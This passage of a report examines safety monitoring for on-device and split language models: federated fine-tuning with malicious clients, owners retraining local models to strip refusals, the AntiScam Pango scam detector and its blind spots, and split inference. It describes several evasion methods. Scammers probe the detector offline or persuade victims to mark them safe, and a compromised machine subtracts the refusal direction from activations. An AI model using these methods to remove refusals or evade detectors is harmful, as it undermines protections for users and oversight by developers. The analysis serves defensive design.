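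The sampling made defence harder. When a server picks three clients at random from these ten, at least two of them are harmful in 22 of the 120 possible selections, or 18%. In those rounds, a defence that follows the majority will favour the harmful clients. A system that averages updates from hundreds of phones per round would rarely have this problem if 30% of the phones were harmful. Ye and colleagues also tried 50 and 100 clients with the same share of harmful ones, and the two defences they tested there did no better.

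After the last round, the server repaired the combined adapter by training it on 1,000 examples from another language model, some with ordinary answers and some with refusals. This worked because it didn't depend on identifying malicious clients. The model became safer than it had been with only honest clients, probably because their chats contained relatively few refusals. Its score on a conversation test fell by at most 0.3 points out of 10. The share of safe replies recovered less with other sources of examples, reaching only 13% to 44% with an existing dataset and 58% to 73% with examples from the model under repair.

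These 2024 experiments used plainly worded requests and did not check for excessive refusals. The repair came only at the end, whereas phones in a live system receive a new adapter every round and may use it immediately. A careful operator would repair and test the adapter before each release, although further training by clients could weaken it again.

### When the owner does the retraining

All these repairs depend on someone who wants the model to refuse. An owner who doesn't want that can skip them and train the model on harmful examples. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which cheap training of adapters on quantized models cut refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. The owner doesn't need a data centre either, since training on short personal histories took a median of 3 minutes on Geyko and colleagues' iPhone.

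Fraser and colleagues got a different result when the provider kept the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service on the same kind of harmless data, and the model became less likely to fulfil harmful requests. The service's log mentioned a safety evaluation, and OpenAI flagged the researchers' account during their tests, but a phone that trains offline has no such checks.

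When a device's owner has the model's weights, filtering the training data holds up longer than any other safeguard, but it helps only with harms that require special knowledge.

Keeping the weights secret in protected memory would also hinder such an owner. But if the vendor offers personalisation, the training has to run in protected memory too, and would need several gigabytes of it. The owner would still supply the examples, so the vendor would have to test each new adapter before the phone could use it, as OpenAI appears to do on its servers, and also prevent the owner from accessing the test.

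## Scam detection and split models without a central monitor

A model on a phone can also be a safeguard itself, protecting the phone's owner from other people. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a scam detector that Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, are building for Android. The detector uses small versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, to look for scams in private chats and sends no chat data to the cloud. Because the chats stay private, its developers can't see when it goes wrong.

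Scams make up more than half of the crime cases in Singapore and have cost victims over 4 billion Singapore dollars since 2019, according to a 2026 report by the Thai news site Post Today. Existing tools scan messages in the cloud, so they can't check encrypted ones (Siew, 2026, *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*). A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so a detector on the phone can check encrypted messages too.

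On 4 November, GovTech presented a test version of an app called AntiScam Pango. *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026) reports that GovTech developed the app with Google DeepMind. It is probably the first public version of the October detector, since the partners and purpose are the same.

### What triggers a warning

Google and GovTech trained the detector on anonymised scam reports and information about how scammers in Singapore work, without using people's private conversations, according to Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone*. The local material should help it recognise scammers posing as Singapore banks, public bodies or well-known people. Siew says the makers will keep training the model as scams change.

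Detection has two stages. A light program checks each incoming message for signs of risk. If it finds any, a specialised Gemma model reads more of the conversation and looks for manipulation, such as impersonation or an unusual request. Punto Informatico gives the example of a false recruiter who chats normally for several days and then asks for a fee to complete the hiring. Most of these messages would look harmless on their own. It is unclear how early in such a conversation the detector would react.

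Running the larger Gemma model only when needed saves battery, but scams that the light program misses never reach the Gemma model. If the light program caught 90% of scams and the Gemma model recognised 90% of those, the pair would catch 81%.

AntiScam Pango's help page *Will the app slow down my phone or drain the battery?* describes two modes. Standard Protection runs on any supported phone and has "minimal battery impact". Enhanced Protection is better at spotting scams without obvious warning words, but it drains the battery a little faster and runs only on newer phones with more memory. The Gemma model may run only in the enhanced mode, in which case people with cheaper phones would get much weaker protection.

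None of these accounts gives the model's size, compression method or speed, but the app's memory requirements suggest that the model is very small. The app needs 6 GB of RAM, according to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026), and Pango recommends 8 GB or more. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters would take about 0.56 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, which would fit in such a phone's free memory.

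When the app detects a possible scam, it shows a warning and the reasons for it. It doesn't block or delete anything, so a false alarm interrupts the user briefly but doesn't make them lose a message.

The app gets messages from Android's notifications. Pango says the app reads only the preview text of new messages and cannot open the messaging apps or scroll back through a chat. Notifications mostly show what other people write, so the detector probably receives little of what the victim writes, such as a reply agreeing to pay.

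Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* warns that the app may not scan messages in a muted chat, or ones that arrive while the user is reading the conversation. The second gap is serious because a user is likely to have the chat open when a scammer is pressing them to transfer money immediately, and new messages may then produce no notification. The app covers only SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram, so a scammer can move the conversation to another service. Pango explains that there is no iPhone version because iOS doesn't let apps read the text of notifications.

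### What 89% accuracy could mean

Post Today reports that the detector is 89% accurate but doesn't describe the test. It also says that people in Singapore could use the detector from 14 October, but Punto Informatico reported that same day that it was not yet available to the public. Punto Informatico added that Google had given no detailed figures on the detector's effectiveness or false alarms. The 89% figure therefore warrants some caution.

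Even if the figure is right, very different detectors could earn it. In a test with equal numbers of scams and harmless chats,

accuracy = (share of scams caught + share of harmless chats passed) / 2

A detector that catches 78% of scams and never raises a false alarm scores 89%, the same as one that catches every scam but flags 22% of harmless chats. If 5 of someone's 1,000 conversations were scams, the first detector would catch about 4 of them with no false alarms. The second would catch all 5 but raise about 219 false alarms, after which few people would still read the warnings. Accuracy on realistic data would be no better a measure, because a detector that never gave a warning would be correct for 99.5% of these conversations.

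The makers would need to publish the share of scams caught and the share of harmless chats flagged, both counted per conversation. They should also report how many messages the scammer had sent before the warning, because a warning does little good after the victim has paid.

### How errors reach the makers

A company that scanned chats on a server could have people label a random sample of conversations, then calculate how often its detector missed scams and how often it flagged harmless messages. GovTech and Google instead depend on what users choose to send. According to Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?*, two kinds of information can leave the phone. If a user reports a message, the app sends the message and the sender's number or handle. If the user turns on analytics, which are off by default, the app sends aggregated information about the scam patterns it detects, without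 message contents.

For false alarms, Pango's *What happens if a safe message gets flagged by mistake?* tells users to tap "Mark as Safe", which dismisses the warning and adds the sender to a list that stays on the phone. This table shows what the makers can learn from each outcome.

| What happened | What the makers can learn |
|---|---|
| Correct warning | The message, if the user reports it, or the pattern, if analytics are on |
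| False alarm | Nothing from "Mark as Safe"; with analytics on, probably the same pattern as a correct warning |
| Missed scam | The message, if the victim later recognises the scam and reports it |
| Message the app never scanned | Nothing, unless the user reports it |

New training data will therefore consist mainly of scams that somebody recognised. A model trained on them will get better at detecting the scams people already notice, while the most convincing ones may never enter the data. Google's existing detector in its Messages app has the same limitation. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes it as an on-device model that warns users during a conversation, and Google told The Stack that it improves the AI using only messages that users flag.

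"Mark as Safe" also creates a weakness, because the app stops flagging messages from senders on the list. A scammer who has already gained someone's trust could claim that the warning is a common fault and ask the victim to mark them as safe. The makers would not find out that warnings had stopped for that sender.

The app could measure false alarms without revealing much about any one person by using randomised response, a technique from survey research. Once a week, each phone would toss a virtual coin. On heads it would report truthfully whether its owner had marked a warning as safe. On tails it would toss again and report "yes" or "no" at random. A single "yes" would then prove little, but across many phones

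share reporting "yes" = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

If 30% of 10,000 phones reported "yes", the true share would be about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points. GovTech could see whether a new version raised more false alarms than the old one, though not which messages caused them. People who accept data collection may differ from those who don't, so the estimate would describe only the phones that took part.

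Scammers can test the detector as much as they like. Radar Digital reports that the app is on the Google Play Store and scans messages without an internet connection. A scammer can install it on a spare phone, try different wordings, and keep one that produces no warning. No server logs these attempts. An attacker may not even need the app, because the weights of ordinary Gemma models are public, and Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can develop an attack on a full-precision stand-in and then use it on a quantized model.

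### Old versions and recalls

When the makers find an error, they have to get the correction onto users' phones. Pango's *How does the on-device AI work?* says the app downloads the model once, at installation, and mentions no later download. The promised retraining will help existing users only if the app or the model also receives updates.

ScamShield, the Singapore government's older anti-scam app, is easier to correct in one respect. According to Pango, it blocks calls and filters SMS from numbers that people have reported. If a number is on the list by mistake, staff can delete that entry without affecting the others. A model has no single entry to delete, so its makers have to retrain it, check that nothing else got worse, and send out the whole file or an adapter.

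Phones do not all take an update at once. Suppose that a share f of them never updates, because they stay offline or have no free storage, and that a share p of the others still on the old version updates each week. After n weeks,

share on the old version = f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of phones never update (f) and 20% of the other phones still running the old version update each week (p), 44% of all phones would still run the old version after four weeks and 12% after twelve. These rates are invented for illustration. Faster updating cannot bring the share below f, whereas a server has only one version to correct.

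The mixture of versions also makes reports harder to interpret. If complaints about a bank's delivery notices double, the cause could be a new model, an old model processing a new kind of notice, or a change in Android's notifications. Each report should therefore include the model and app versions, which identify the build without exposing the chat.

Withdrawing a model is harder than replacing it, because the phone has to stop using something that still works. An app could check a list of withdrawn versions whenever it goes online, but an offline phone would keep using the faulty version. An expiry date would cover offline phones too. If a model stopped working after 90 days without renewal, no phone could run a version more than 90 days after its withdrawal unless the owner altered the app or the phone's clock.

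Whether an app should stop running an expired model depends on what the model does. An old scam detector misses new scams but still catches many familiar ones, so switching it off would usually leave the user worse off. A chat model that gives dangerous medical advice does more harm than having no model, so the app should stop it until the phone has a corrected version. Developers have to build in this behavior before release, because afterwards they can't reach the phones that most need it.

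### One prompt on three machines

Split inference, which runs one model across several machines that each compute some of its layers, raises a different monitoring problem. It lets people use a model too big for any one of their devices. The machines can belong to one household, or a phone can compute some of the layers and a data centre the rest.

Take Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and needs about 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. A phone could hold the first 8 layers, a laptop the next 12 and a home gateway the last 12. A prompt of 100 tokens would then travel as follows:

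1. The phone converts each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, runs its 8 layers and sends the resulting activations to the laptop. At 16 bits per number this is 100 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 0.82 MB, roughly 2,000 times the size of the text.
2. The laptop runs its 12 layers and sends the same amount of data to the gateway.
3. The gateway runs the last 12 layers, picks the first token of the reply and sends it to the phone.
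4. The phone displays the token and runs it through its own layers, and the cycle repeats with 8 kilobytes per link for each new token.

Each machine stores the key-value cache for its own layers. If each trip between machines takes 5 milliseconds, the three trips needed for each token add 15 milliseconds, or 6 seconds over a 400-token reply.

The laptop never receives the prompt as text, so an ordinary guard model there would have nothing to read. The places where a check can run depend on what it needs:

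| Check | What it needs | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The text of the prompt | Phone |
| Output filter | The text of the reply | Gateway or phone |
| Guard that reads prompt and reply together | Both texts | Phone |
| Activation-based check | The activations of a layer | Any of the three, on its own layers |

The phone is the only machine that can run every kind of text filter, but it has the least memory. It could send the prompt's text to a guard on the gateway, though the prompt would then no longer be private. The developer could also move the model's last layers back to the phone, so no other machine would receive the reply as text. The phone would then have to do all the text filtering.

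An activation-based check takes much less computation. For this model, a linear probe like the one in Q-realign, for example, would take 4,096 multiplications per token, about a fifty-thousandth of the work in one layer. Such probes were more than 90% accurate in every layer in Tan and colleagues' tests, so a useful check might be possible even on the machine with the earliest layers. But those tests used whole models on one machine. A 90% accurate probe would also flag far too many harmless prompts for a developer to block every flagged prompt, and the developer would have to fit a new probe for each build and layer.

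### What the activations give away

A probe works because activations carry the meaning of the prompt, which also makes them a privacy risk. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed private prompts from the activations that machines exchanged during split inference. Huang and colleagues warn that activations can be turned back into information about the input, even though they are long lists of numbers that seem to hide it. The phone can't leave the prompt's content out of the activations, because the later layers need it to write a relevant reply. The risk grows when a model works as an assistant, because its activations can also reflect retrieved documents and tool output.

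Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders on the network from reading the activations. At 1 GB per second, a plausible rate for a recent phone's encryption hardware, encrypting the 0.82 MB takes less than a millisecond. But the receiving machine has to decrypt the activations to compute with them, so a stranger who owns that machine can try to reconstruct the prompt.

Li and colleagues therefore also recommend trusted hardware, such as the protected memory in TZ-LLM, to hide the activations from the machine's owner. TZ-LLM added a modest delay on a single device, but a split model would have network delay as well. Computing directly on encrypted numbers is possible, but still far too slow for ordinary chat with a model of this size.

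The phone can also add random noise to the activations before it sends them, and Huang and colleagues include noise-calibrated split inference in their recommended procedure. More noise makes the prompt harder to reconstruct but the reply less accurate. Noise could also change whether the model refuses a request, as Kaya's random changes to weights did in individual cases, so a developer should test refusals with the noise on.

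These protections conflict with monitoring. If noise or encryption hides a prompt's meaning from the laptop, the laptop can't check whether the prompt is harmful. Trusted hardware can resolve this conflict, because a probe can run inside the protected memory and release only a warning, without showing the activations to the machine's owner.

A machine in the chain can also interfere with the reply. Li and colleagues note that a compromised machine can modify activations before passing them on, without changing any weights. For example, the laptop could subtract the refusal direction from the activations in each of its 12 layers, and the phone would receive a fluent answer where the intact model would have refused. Later layers might restore some of the refusal, so the attack might work only partly. The phone would have no easy way to notice the change, although it could still run an output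 filter on the text. A trusted machine could also repeat a random sample of the laptop's calculations and compare the results, allowing for rounding differences between chips.

Updates also need coordination. If the phone has the new version of its 8 layers while the laptop and gateway still have the old version of theirs, the three together form a model that nobody has tested. The machines should compare version numbers before they start and run the model only if they match.

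A company that keeps some of a model's layers on its own server retains some of the control it would lose if the model ran entirely on the phone. It can count requests per account, run a probe on the activations it receives, and ban accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty model at once by switching off the server's layers, because the phone's layers can't produce a reply alone. However, the user needs a connection for every token and has to send the company activations that may reveal the prompt.
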